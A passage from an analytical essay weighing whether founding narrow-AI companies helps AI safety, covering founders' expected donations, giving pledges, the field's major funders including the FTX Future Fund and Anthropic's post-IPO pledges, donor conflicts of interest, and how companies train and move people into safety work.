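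A fixed wait of eight years is also a simplification, because some founders sell much earlier. If exits arrive at a steady yearly rate e, the fraction of the money that comes in time is roughly e / (e + h). With e at 6.4%, that is 39% when h is 10% and 20% when h is 25%. The 20% figure is twice what the fixed wait gives, because with a short deadline almost all of the money that comes in time is from the few early exits. But the formula assumes that a company is as likely to have a huge exit in its second year as in its tenth, which is too optimistic for most companies.

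Fast progress in AI could leave the founder of an AI company less time to donate, but it could also let her sell the company sooner. If she expects transformative AI by 2030, she may reasonably expect buyers to pay a great deal for AI companies in 2028. She would still have to sell while buyers are willing to pay that much, and most founders of fast-growing companies are under pressure not to sell.

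### Why a donor might accept these odds

The median founder receives nothing and so has nothing to give. This would put most people off, and the newer data allow a rough estimate of how much. Azevedo and colleagues calculate that someone who cared only about the average payoff would accept a pay cut of about $463,000 a year to become a founder. Someone with fairly ordinary caution about money, $1 million in savings and a job paying $367,000 after tax would accept a cut of only $77,000, about a sixth as much, because the first few million dollars would matter far more to her own life than the next hundred million.

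80,000 Hours' *Salary or startup* (2012) argues that wanting to help others can tip this choice towards founding. Charities can keep finding uses for money long after one person would run out, so a founder who plans to give most of a fortune away should come closer to caring only about the average payoff. Tomasik partly agrees, but thinks altruists should still be somewhat cautious, because the best opportunities get funded first and each further million does less good.

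The case is stronger for a donor or movement that supports many founders. On the newer averages, a hundred founders of separate companies would receive $720 million in total. Two would get about $290 million each, fourteen would get about $10 million each, and the other 84 would get nothing. If they all gave half, they would give $360 million, and nobody would need to predict which two would receive the most.

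A smaller group of start-ups may easily include no big winners. If each of the 24 start-ups from AIM's Founding to Give programme had a 2% chance of a payoff in the top group, there would be a 62% chance that none of them got one. AIM's view that such a programme needs hundreds of companies a year therefore seems sensible.

Founders can also share the risk among themselves. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* suggests windfall trusts, in which people working on safety start-ups each hold a little equity in the other participating companies. If our hundred founders each put a tenth of their payoff into a common fund, it would collect $72 million and pay each of them $720,000. The expected donation wouldn't change, but people who can't afford to end up with nothing might be more willing to start a company.

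Pooling works well against bad luck that affects a single company, such as a quarrel between co-founders or the loss of a big customer. It works much less well when the same event affects every company in the pool. A hundred companies selling applications built on the same few models could all lose their business if the frontier developers started offering those applications themselves, or if investors stopped funding AI.

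Pooling founders doesn't reduce the risk that the money comes too late. With an eight-year wait and a 25% chance each year of running out of time, the expected useful donation from the hundred founders is $36 million, made up of a 90% chance of nothing and a 10% chance of $360 million. A donor who thinks time is that short would have to be willing to lose everything she put in, however many founders she backed.

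### Whether founders keep their promises

The examples assume that founders give half, but at the time of founding that is only an intention. Once the money arrives, a founder may decide, for example, that her family needs more than she thought, or that her next company will do more good than a charity would.

Founders Pledge, a charity started in London in 2015, tries to prevent this by getting entrepreneurs to commit a percentage of their personal exit proceeds in a legally binding agreement. Its members have pledged many times what they have given so far, but this doesn't mean that most of them have broken their pledges. Much of the pledged money exists only as the estimated value of private shares, and a founder owes nothing until she sells. Measuring whether pledges are kept would require counting only founders who have had an exit and comparing what each one owed with what she gave.

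The Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010, is a less encouraging comparison. Its signatories are billionaires who promise to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills, but the promise isn't legally binding. In *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank critical of this kind of philanthropy, judged that only eight of the 22 signatories who had died had kept it. Many living signatories have grown richer faster than they have given money away. The signatories' record shows that a public promise isn't enough by itself, but it is a poor guide to what a 35-year-old founder with a binding pledge will do, because most signatories are older people with established fortunes and no contract.

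A binding pledge still leaves two gaps. The first is timing. In the United States, a founder can meet a pledge by putting money into a donor-advised fund, an account from which she recommends grants, and the law sets no deadline for paying the money out. A founder who sells in year eight and makes her grants in year twelve has a T of twelve. If there is a 10% chance each year that it becomes too late for the grants to help, the four-year delay reduces their expected value by about a third.

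The other gap is the choice of cause, which pledges of this kind usually leave to the founder. If 80% of founders keep their promises and half of the money goes to AI safety, the $1.55 million in the example falls to about $620,000. Those percentages are guesses, but leaving them out of the formula amounts to assuming 100% for both.

The size of a pledge's threshold matters much less. On the newer averages, AIM's $900,000 exemption would lower the expected donation only from $3.6 million to about $3.5 million, because nearly all the money comes from payoffs far above $900,000.

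### What the same person could do instead

A person who can raise venture capital can usually also get a well-paid job and give part of her salary every year, starting immediately. At a 10% chance of lateness, she would have to give about $300,000 a year for eight years to match a founder's expected $1.55 million. At 25%, about $130,000 a year would be enough, because her early gifts would arrive while they can still help.

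The table compares the expected useful contribution over eight years. It assumes that the founder has venture backing and receives the newer average payoff. The three salaries are after tax and are the same ones Azevedo and colleagues use in their comparison. The fractions given away are illustrative. The last row values a year of direct safety work at $250,000, the cost of a researcher in the hypothetical consulting firm above.

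| Choice | 10% yearly chance of being too late | 25% yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Found a company, give half in year eight | $1.55 million | $0.36 million |
| Earn $194,000 a year, give 20% | $0.20 million | $0.10 million |
| Earn $367,000 a year, give 30% | $0.56 million | $0.30 million |
| Earn $1.13 million a year, give half | $2.9 million | $1.5 million |
| Do safety research | $1.3 million | $0.67 million |

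Founding looks good for someone whose alternative is an ordinary engineering salary, at least if there is time. But the people most likely to build a valuable AI company are often those whom frontier developers would pay the most, so they give up more by founding. Azevedo and colleagues find that even someone who cares only about average income would be $4.9 million worse off founding a company than keeping a job that pays $1.13 million a year after tax, though she would be $3.3 million better off founding than keeping the $194,000 job.

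Some senior researchers at frontier developers earn over a million dollars a year, though often largely in shares that they may not be able to sell whenever they like. Those who don't work on safety also help make general models more capable, and donating half their income may not make up for that.

At a 10% chance of lateness, the founder's expected donation would pay for about six years of a researcher's time. Eight years of her own safety research, discounted in the same way, count as about five, so the result could reverse if she were slightly better at research than the person her money would hire. At a 25% chance, her own work is worth nearly twice as much as her expected donation. A shortage of talent would favour her own work further, while a shortage of computing would favour the donation. In any of these cases, someone with little aptitude for research has a good reason to try business.

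Tomasik concludes from his own default assumptions that founding is slightly better per hour worked than a salaried job, but warns that other plausible assumptions easily reverse this. Trying to found a company risks less than the full comparison suggests, because someone who has not raised money after 18 months can go back to research or a salaried job then, instead of after eight years. Founders lose the most when their company raises enough to keep going for a decade but never becomes valuable enough to pay them anything.

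## Whose fortunes have paid for AI safety work

AI safety work already has wealthy donors, so one can test the money premise by looking at how those donors got rich.

### How much money the field receives

The AI safety field spent about $9 million in 2017, according to an estimate in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from a platform that funds small projects, lists the main grantmakers and how much each gives. Its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026.

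The 2026 figure is probably too high. It includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had not published a list of its AI grants. It also includes $200 million from the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, a target that Longview has since taken off its website. Without the OpenAI Foundation's money, and with Longview at its 2025 level of $60 million, the total is about $1.5 billion. That total still counts some money twice, because some grantmakers fund one another.

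Most of the growth comes from one organisation. In 2024, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training people for the field. In 2025 it committed $351 million. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone.

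These totals cover only grants, so they leave out frontier developers' own safety teams, government institutes and investment in safety companies. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts about $268 million of venture capital in safety start-ups and claims that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. But its data include only about $1 million in interpretability grants, which seems far too low, so it may be missing a lot of philanthropic money.

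### The largest donors

Trace, a database that Manifund's staff described in *Announcing Trace*, covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding since 2003, including estimates. It lists more than 700 funders, but a handful of people account for much of the money.

Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Facebook in 2004 and left in 2008 to start Asana, which sells software for managing work. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's grants. In December 2024, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* put Good Ventures' share of philanthropic AI safety money at more than half. Coefficient has since found other donors, who account for over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it gave to all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. If those donors also supplied a fifth of its AI safety money, Moskovitz and Tuna still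 gave about $330 million to AI safety that year, or 58% of the field's total.

Jaan Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype, the internet telephone service. In 2020 he pledged to make annual donations for five years, each worth at least 20,000 ether (a cryptocurrency) at that year's lowest price. He reports in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that he owed $42 million for 2024 and funded $51 million of grants. Much of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that 86% of that year's round went to AI.

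Two other donors made their money in cryptocurrency. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum network, gave tokens to the Future of Life Institute in 2021. *Longtermist Funders* values them at $665.8 million, but the price would have fallen if the institute had tried to sell them all at once. The institute runs its own campaigns as well as making grants, and its listed grants for 2025 total just $7 million.

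Jed McCaleb founded the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox and co-founded the payment networks Ripple and Stellar. His Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund reports that the money doesn't seem to have materialised and that the announcement is no longer on the fund's website.

| Donor | Source of the fortune | Did it come from AI? | Money for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
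| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Facebook | No | Most of Coefficient's $409 million in 2025 and its expected $1 billion in 2026 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Skype, later cryptocurrency | Partly, through shares in frontier developers | $51 million in 2024, mostly for AI; $34 million of SFF's main round in 2026 |
| Vitalik Buterin | Ethereum | No | Tokens valued at $665.8 million in 2021 |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | Cryptocurrency trading and the FTX exchange | No | Part of about $160 million committed to various causes in 2022 |
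| Jed McCaleb | Cryptocurrency | No | $20 million a year announced, with little sign of payment |
| Eric and Wendy Schmidt | Google | No, mainly search advertising | $10 million in 2025; $20 million expected in 2026 |
| Jan Beckers | Technology investing | Unclear | €50 million promised over three to seven years from September 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Shares in OpenAI | Yes, a frontier developer | Nothing in 2025; an estimated $250 million in 2026 |

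### Looking for a narrow-AI fortune

Fortunes made in technology have paid for most AI safety work. None of them clearly came from a narrow-AI company, though a few may have.

Mercor is the closest example of a narrow-AI company funding safety work. It began by using AI to interview job applicants and match them to employers, which is almost exactly the business Eric Ho suggested. In September 2026 it committed $5 million to safety research, including time from the experts on its platform. That is about 0.3% of the field's grants for the year. Mercor also now earns much of its income by supplying people who help frontier developers train their models, so this money comes partly from building general AI.

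Faculty, a London company that builds machine-learning systems for businesses and governments, is a better example of narrow AI. Tallinn's investment firm, Metaplanet, owned just under 9% of it in 2020, according to Fortune (2020). Accenture agreed to buy Faculty in January 2026, at a reported price of more than $1 billion. If Metaplanet still held that stake, it would be worth around $90 million, or nearly two years of Tallinn's giving at the 2024 rate. But the safety money on record went from Tallinn to Faculty. He donated cryptocurrency worth about $434,000 in 2018 and another $316,000 in 2020 to support safety research there.

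AE Studio's consulting income pays mainly for its own research team, so the firm is not a large funder of the field.

Whether narrow AI has paid for most AI safety work depends on whether Facebook and Google count as narrow-AI companies. They use machine learning to rank posts and choose advertisements, and much of their growth since 2012 has depended on it. But Facebook became valuable because people wanted to be where their friends were, which a founder can't repeat by automating phone calls.

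The absence of narrow-AI fortunes among large donors is weak evidence that narrow-AI companies can't produce such donors, because there are so few of them. If one in twenty technology fortunes came from narrow AI, a random group of seven would include no narrow-AI fortunes 70% of the time. The companies may also be too young to have produced large donors. Moskovitz and Tuna made their first large AI safety grants about twelve years after he co-founded Facebook, and a founder who started a machine-learning company in 2014 would only now have had that long.

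However, there is little sign of a new group of donors emerging. The July 2026 *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, were long established, and that AI's rising prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly persuaded donors.

Moskovitz and Tallinn were already rich when they became interested in AI safety. Tallinn started reading about the dangers in 2009, four years after eBay bought Skype. Their histories support trying to persuade rich founders, which takes much less time than trying to become one. They aren't evidence about whether someone who founds a company in order to give will succeed.

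### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried did start out with that intention. As a student he took up earning to give, which means choosing a career for the money one can donate. He co-founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. Alameda was not an AI company. Its early profits came from buying bitcoin in the United States and selling it in Japan, where the price was higher. Otherwise he followed the recommended path, and in much less time than the eight years in the examples above. By early 2022 investors valued FTX at $32 billion.

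In February 2022 FTX's philanthropic arm launched the Future Fund. It planned to give at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, to AI safety, preventing pandemics and other causes with long-term effects. It gave more than a hundred people their own budgets to make grants from. By the end of June the fund had reported 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, and by September it had committed more than $160 million.

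In November, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX, which could not repay them because Alameda had been spending the money. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of its grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. People who had left jobs or hired staff relying on a grant had to find other money quickly. Open Philanthropy, one of the few funders they could turn to, invited them to apply.

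Grantees also risked losing money they had already received. Under American bankruptcy law, administrators can try to recover gifts made in the two years before a bankruptcy if the giver was insolvent at the time, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. Effective Ventures, the parent of 80,000 Hours and several other charities, agreed to pay back about $26.8 million, as much as it had received from FTX and related sources in 2022. The Alignment Research Center said that its $1.25 million grant morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors and that it would return the money. In 2023 the administrators went to court for information about $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received.

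The formula for a founder's expected donation doesn't include this risk, because it assumes that the grantee keeps the gift. A grantee can reduce the risk by keeping a reserve, or by having donors whose money doesn't come from the same business. Neither is easy for a new organisation whose only grant is from the donor in trouble.

The bankruptcy also cost the estate most of the potential gains on its Anthropic shares. FTX and Alameda had invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, and in 2024 the administrators sold the shares, about 8% of the company, for roughly $1.3 billion to repay creditors. Even if later funding rounds had reduced that stake to 2%, it would have been worth $30 billion when Anthropic went public. But none of this money was really Bankman-Fried's to give, because he had been spending customers' deposits, and in 2023 a jury convicted him of defrauding them.

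### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic is a frontier developer, but it is a useful comparison because many of its founders and early staff were worried about AI before they became rich, as the narrow-AI founders in this argument would be.

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, and trading began the next day. The company raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous listing (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three separate sources of charitable money.

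Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. A month before the company's listing, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the pledge using the last private share price. At the listing price, it was worth $112 billion. But Anthropic's listing filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the founders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients.

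Anthropic's staff have pledged shares too. About half take part in a programme in which the company adds three shares for each one a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each share a newer employee pledges. TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, the staff pledges were worth $23 billion and the company's match another $53 billion.

The company has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into a Public Benefit Fund. It has not said when the fund will start giving the money away.

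Most of this wealth can't be sold or donated yet. After a listing, insiders usually have to wait before selling their shares, a period called a lockup. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*). Many can't sell or donate most of the rest until spring 2027 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The founders' lockup can last until November 2027, though some of their shares may be released around May.

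The founders already have cash. Each made about $280 million by selling shares in the listing, according to Bond (2026) in *Critics are worried about Anthropic's influence after first day of public trading*. Together they made nearly $2 billion before tax, more than all the AI safety grants expected for 2026. The lockup doesn't prevent them from using that money to pay for safety work now.

A share price can also change faster than anyone can make grants. Anthropic's closing price fell from $97.17 on the first day to $87.64 two trading days later. This cut the value of the founders' pledge by about $13 billion, more than four times all the AI safety funding that Trace has recorded since 2003.

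The money may not go to AI safety, either. Pollard describes global health and animal welfare charities that hope for a share of it. Anthropic's own recent commitments include $50 million for charities around San Francisco, $200 million to study and address AI's effects on work, and $150 million for a fellowship that helps charities use AI. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

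*AI safety philanthropic capital* models how much money might reach the field after all these steps. It starts with about $311 billion in assets, almost all of it the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the Anthropic founders' shares, and ends with $6.8 billion a year for AI safety, strictly defined. That is about 2% of the assets, but more than four times the 2026 total. In the model, available money jumps in 2028.

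If that estimate is even roughly right, it weakens the financial case for founding a narrow-AI company. A hundred venture-backed founders with average luck, each giving half, would donate about $360 million in total. At the model's rate of $6.8 billion a year, matching that would take less than three weeks. A founder's donation might still matter a great deal if it came sooner or paid for something that donors with shares in frontier developers would rather not support.

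### Donors who own part of what their grantees judge

Many safety groups test frontier developers' models, criticise their policies or campaign for laws that would slow them down. A donor whose fortune is in one of these companies could lose money if such a group succeeds. Even if the donor forbids nothing, a group that hopes for another grant may choose to criticise other companies instead.

The Next Web argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI increasingly depends on the market value of frontier AI companies. It says Coefficient, which has directed about $7 billion to all causes since 2014, will probably benefit most from the new money. A crash in AI shares would then cut budgets across the field at once, as the FTX collapse did on a smaller scale.

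Having donors who own AI shares may also help. If AI advances quickly, the shares should rise, so the donors will have the most to give when the danger is greatest. Effective altruists call this mission hedging. It works only if the donors sell in time and are willing to fund work that may lower the value of their remaining shares.

This conflict is older than Anthropic's listing, because several of the field's established funders had a financial interest in the company from early on. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, the investors it named included Tallinn, Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The center is now called Macroscopic and plans to give up to $100 million to its causes in 2026.

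Some grantmakers limit their financial ties to AI companies. Manifund reports that the Astralis Foundation, which funds safety work mainly in Europe and Asia, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. When Coefficient and Good Ventures invest in for-profit AI or biosecurity companies, they now by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial interest in companies their policy grants might affect. But this rule doesn't cover a new donor whose wealth is still in Anthropic shares.

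A founder whose money came from a call-answering service would be freer to fund criticism of Anthropic, provided the service didn't depend on Anthropic's models. This may be the best financial reason left for founding a narrow-AI company. It applies even to fairly small gifts, because an organisation with ten donors, none of them dominant, can offend any one of them and still keep most of its funding.

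### What Tallinn invests in now

Tallinn invested early in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and led Anthropic's 2021 funding round. He reasoned that these companies would raise money anyway, so it was better for some of it to come from someone who cared about safety and could try to influence them from inside.

He later had doubts. Semafor interviewed him in April 2023 for an article whose headline said he thought he had failed. He was glad that a developer as concerned with safety as Anthropic existed, but he also saw it as proliferation because it was one more company building dangerous technology. The money he had displaced could also go to a competitor.

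His donations now support attempts to restrain such companies. According to Manifund, his priorities for SFF include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. He has also promised at least $5 million towards a prize for frontier developers that inspect one another's security.

Metaplanet still invests in AI, including narrow AI. In November 2026 it co-led a $2.2 million round for Sequent, a London start-up whose AI searches for mathematical proofs that software obeys its safety rules. An engineer states a rule in plain language, such as "no user can withdraw more than their balance". A separate program that uses no AI checks every step of any proof the AI finds. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* that the start-up's first paying customer is Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange.

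An investor like Tallinn can back dozens of companies like Sequent without giving up his career for any of them, and any profit goes to someone who already funds AI safety work. But if Metaplanet owned a tenth of Sequent at the time of a sale, the price would have to be about $510 million for that share to cover one year of Tallinn's giving at the 2024 rate.

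## Recruiting and training people, and where they go next

A company can supply people to AI safety work years before an exit provides any money. To do so, it has to attract people who wouldn't otherwise work on AI safety, teach them something useful, and then lose some of them to safety work.

### What draws people to a company

Companies can offer shares, which non-profits can't. But shares in an ordinary start-up are worth less to employees than they may sound. Suppose an early engineer gets options on 0.5% of a company, and investors then buy a fifth of it in each of three later rounds. She is left with about 0.26%, so a $100 million sale brings her about $256,000, less what she pays for the shares. Over eight years that is $32,000 a year before subtracting what she paid, and most start-ups never pay out anything.

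A non-profit with generous donors can also pay well. OpenAI was still a non-profit in 2016, when it paid the researcher Ilya Sutskever more than $1.9 million. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2022) uses his pay to show why universities struggle to keep their best AI researchers.

Status may matter more than pay. Landes and Mawby think many talented people would much rather build a product with millions of users than publish research reports. Ho (2023), in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, also expects companies to attract "a different pool of talent". This is plausible, but people who join a call-answering company to build a popular product may have no interest in safety. If 2% later move to safety work, a company with 200 engineers supplies four people, fewer than a good training programme can find in a single intake.

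### Eric Ho's path from RippleMatch to Goodfire

Ho's career is the clearest example for the argument. According to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, he started RippleMatch in 2016 after a frustrating job search in his last year at Yale. The company used AI to match early-career job seekers with employers. By 2023 it had raised about $80 million, and about a tenth of the Fortune 500 were customers. RippleMatch's founding engineer, Dan Balsam, led its core platform and machine-learning teams, according to *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024).

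Around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, Balsam took charge of adding generative AI to RippleMatch's recruiting product. In *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2024 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he recalls that the models were powerful but hard to build with, because he couldn't see how they reached their answers. RippleMatch couldn't guarantee that a language model would treat applicants without bias, so it couldn't use one for some tasks. Balsam soon decided that reducing the risks of AI was the only thing worth working on. Ho had come to the same conclusion, and they handed in their notice within a week of each other.

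Ho spent much of 2023 thinking about how to help. That December he published his list of ideas for companies, said he would start an organisation in the new year, and asked interested people to get in touch. Tom McGrath, who had founded DeepMind's interpretability team, had written a proposal for a business much like the one Ho and Balsam had in mind. People in the field introduced him to the pair, and in June 2024 the three founded Goodfire, an interpretability company that investors now value at $1.25 billion, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*.

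Ho brought experience of raising money, selling to large companies and managing a growing staff. Balsam knew how to build machine-learning systems that work at scale. Interpretability needs that skill too, because its experiments involve storing and processing huge amounts of data from inside a model. The most valuable connection they made at RippleMatch was probably with each other, since they had already worked together for years. But they didn't learn interpretability there. Balsam had to take time off work to catch up on the research, and they met McGrath through interpretability researchers.

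RippleMatch's influence is harder to judge. McGrath was already planning a company before he met his two cofounders, and Contrary Research lists a competitor, Tilde, that started the same year with similar tools. Without Ho, someone would probably still have founded an interpretability company in 2024, though it might have been less well run.

Ho didn't start RippleMatch to prepare for safety work either. Like Moskovitz and Tallinn, he became worried about AI after he had succeeded at something else. Eight years passed between his two companies, so someone who founded a narrow-AI company today and followed the same timetable would start a safety company in 2034. But neither he nor Balsam had to wait for an exit.

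People cite Ho's career because he made the switch. To learn how unusual he is, someone would have to track everyone who founded an AI company around 2016, including those still running one.

### Moves in both directions

A few other people have made similar moves. Buck Shlegeris was an early employee of Triplebyte, which tested software engineers and matched them with employers. He later became chief executive of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems even if they are untrustworthy. Jeremie and Edouard Harris founded SharpestMinds, which paired aspiring data scientists with mentors, and then co-founded Gladstone AI, which wrote a report for the US State Department on the dangers of advanced AI. SharpestMinds fits the argument only loosely, because it trained people for AI jobs rather than selling an AI application.

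Three researchers went the opposite way when they left Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, and founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work. Mercor did too, moving from a business much like RippleMatch's to supplying experts to frontier AI developers.

Ho's list of safety companies included a business very like Mercor's. He thought developers would need specialists in fields such as medicine, finance and biology to write examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. But such specialists can also teach a model to do a banker's job. So knowing where people went after leaving their companies would not be enough to tell whether they were making AI safer.

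### What young companies teach their staff

*Entrepreneurial Spawning* (Gompers, Lerner and Scharfstein, 2005) studied how often employees leave public companies to found their own. It traced the previous employers of 15,297 founders and early executives of 5,112 venture-backed start-ups from 1986 to 1999, and counted how many start-ups had come out of each public company.

After controlling for size, industry and patents, they found that public companies that had once been venture-backed produced 23% more start-ups than those that hadn't. Companies in Silicon Valley produced almost 38% more, and companies with a single line of business produced 19% more than those with several.

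Gompers and colleagues asked which of two stories explains these differences. At Fairchild Semiconductor, engineers learned how to start a company by working beside people who had done it, and got to know investors, suppliers and customers. Of the 67 companies that entered the semiconductor industry between 1957 and 1976, at least 23 had a founder who had worked at Fairchild. At Xerox, researchers invented much of the modern personal computer, but managers wouldn't pay to develop it, so some of the inventors left to develop it themselves. Both things happen, but the figures fit the Fairchild story better. This supports the claim that a young company is a good place to learn how to found another.

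However, people who enjoy risk may be more likely to join young companies. If so, many of the founders who come out of start-ups would have founded something anyway. Gompers and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and their comparison can't separate it from the effect of what people learn at a start-up.

Their results do suggest that the skills carry over to new subjects. Start-ups that came out of companies once backed by venture capital were often only loosely related to the parent's business, so their founders must have relied largely on general knowledge of how to build a company. That knowledge should also help someone starting a safety organisation.

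Fewer people left when their employer's sales were growing unusually fast, which counts against the argument. A fast-growing narrow-AI company gives its best engineers strong reasons to stay. They become more likely to leave when growth slows, which may be too late if the next few years are decisive.

### New people or the same people

If Goodfire hires a researcher from a safety non-profit, the total number of safety researchers stays the same. Landes and Mawby assume that companies mostly hire people who are new to the field. Goodfire's staff show that this is about half true, at least among senior staff.

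In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a 2025 interview, Ho describes the backgrounds of six people on his team, including himself. Three were new to interpretability. Ho and Balsam came from RippleMatch, and Owen Lewis had been working on coding agents at Google. The other three had already worked on interpretability, McGrath at DeepMind, Nick Cammarata at OpenAI and Lee Sharkey at Apollo Research. Ho was naming his best-known colleagues, so the share of newcomers among the rest of the staff is probably higher.

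A researcher who moves also leaves a vacancy, and somebody new may fill it. Suppose a company hires ten safety researchers, four from outside the field and six from non-profits. The field gains four people if the non-profits fill none of the six vacancies with newcomers, seven if they fill three, and ten if they fill all six. The number of applicants for safety jobs therefore matters as much as whom the company hires. But a newcomer can't immediately replace someone with five years' experience, so a non-profit that loses its most senior researcher may be worse off for years even if it fills the post within a month.

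Sharkey's career shows how hard it can be to tell whether companies train people for non-profits or take people from them. He did his early work on sparse autoencoders at Conjecture, then helped start Apollo Research as a non-profit, and then went to Goodfire. Apollo used experience that Conjecture's investors had paid for, and Goodfire now uses experience he gained at Apollo with donors' money. Counting only his latest move, from a non-profit to a company, would miss that the previous one went the other way.

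Companies also hire people from universities who would otherwise have taught others. Gofman and Jin counted 211 AI professors who wholly or partly left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, 149 for jobs in industry and 62 to found start-ups. Gofman and Jin then studied what happened to the students left behind, using a sample of 504 people who founded AI start-ups after graduating from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018.

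They compared universities by how many tenured AI professors they had lost four to six years before a class graduated. A university whose losses were higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how much universities typically differ) produced nearly 5% fewer AI founders. Those founders raised 20% less early funding, or about $1.7 million less each. The effect was strongest among students with a master's degree or doctorate, and when the university had lost experts in deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI.

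Gofman and Jin think the students missed out on knowledge, and they tested several other explanations. Good doctoral students didn't start avoiding the affected universities. The number of other information-technology start-ups didn't fall, as it should have if the university or its city had simply been in decline. Departures one to three years before a class graduated, after most of those students had had a chance to learn from the professors, had no measurable effect. The study is observational, but it is hard to think of another cause that fits all these results.

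The study measured AI start-ups, and people who worry about AI progress may not mind having fewer of them. But safety researchers also learn from experienced supervisors. If they depend on supervisors as much as start-up founders do, a company that hires a leading professor of AI safety reduces the supply of people it will want to hire later.

When a professor leaves, the lost teaching takes years to affect the founding of companies. Students who graduate four years after the departure typically wait another two before founding anything, so a departure in 2026 would mostly affect companies founded from about 2032. Someone who expects dangerous AI before then can largely ignore the lost teaching, just as they would discount a donation due in eight years.

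### When a larger company buys the team

Yaron Singer, one of the professors who left, taught computer science at Harvard. In 2019 he co-founded Robust Intelligence, which tested AI models for weaknesses and blocked harmful inputs. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, agreed to buy the company in 2024 and used its technology in AI Defense, a security product launched in January 2025. Singer went on to lead a group at Cisco that builds AI models for cybersecurity.

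Cisco can offer the testing tools to far more businesses than a start-up could reach. But Cisco now decides what the team works on, and its customers want to protect their own chatbots and data. If Singer's team thought another danger was more important, it would have to persuade Cisco or leave.

Humanloop, a London company, sold software for testing and improving applications built on language models. In August 2025 Anthropic hired its three founders and about a dozen staff without buying the product, which Humanloop shut down. The team stayed together, but its customers had to find another tool. Humanloop had sold to users of many developers' models, and it had now in effect become part of one developer.

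Many people leave soon after a purchase like Cisco's. J. Daniel Kim, a management researcher, compared 230,000 workers whose start-ups had been bought with 1.6 million regular hires. His data came from the US Census Bureau and covered 3,700 acquisitions between 1990 and 2011, according to Recruiting News Network's *The challenge of retaining startup talent after an acquisition*. Somers reports in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here’s why* that 33% of the acquired workers had left within a year, against 12% of regular hires with similar skills and experience.

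Kim's explanation, in *Hiring through Startup Acquisitions*, is that regular hires choose their employer, whereas most people in an acquired start-up have no say in whether it is sold or to whom. Someone who chose a company of 40 people may not want to work for one with 80,000. In *The Challenge of Retaining Startup Talent After an Acquisition* (Kim, 2024), he adds that how many people leave also depends on whether the founders stay and whether the buyer forces the start-up to integrate or relocate. Many who leave start their own companies.

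For a safety company, these departures are a loss. AE Studio values teams that have already finished projects together, and such teams break up quickly at these rates. If each of five key researchers has a 33% chance of leaving within a year, independently of the others, the chance that all five stay is 14%. For five regular hires, it would be 53%.

For a call-answering company, the same departures could help safety. The people leaving are trained, have just received whatever their shares were worth, and have to decide what to do next. A founder who wanted her company to prepare people for safety work could do a lot then, for example by introducing her engineers to research groups before the sale closes.

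### Whether the field is short of founders

Ryan Kidd helps run MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. He argues that the AI safety field undervalues founders. In his view, researchers and prolific writers get the most respect, so people who would be good at building organisations either do research or leave. He thinks the field also starts with few such people, because those cautious enough to worry about an AI catastrophe are seldom the type to win over investors and release a product quickly. Even the field's successful founders mostly work in research-heavy roles.

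Kidd's best evidence is that applications to join MATS are growing 1.8-fold a year and applications to mentor there 2.2-fold, while the number of researchers at work is growing only 1.25-fold. At that rate, the number of researchers would grow about sixfold in eight years. Tenfold growth in that time, the low end of what he has in mind, would require 1.33-fold a year.

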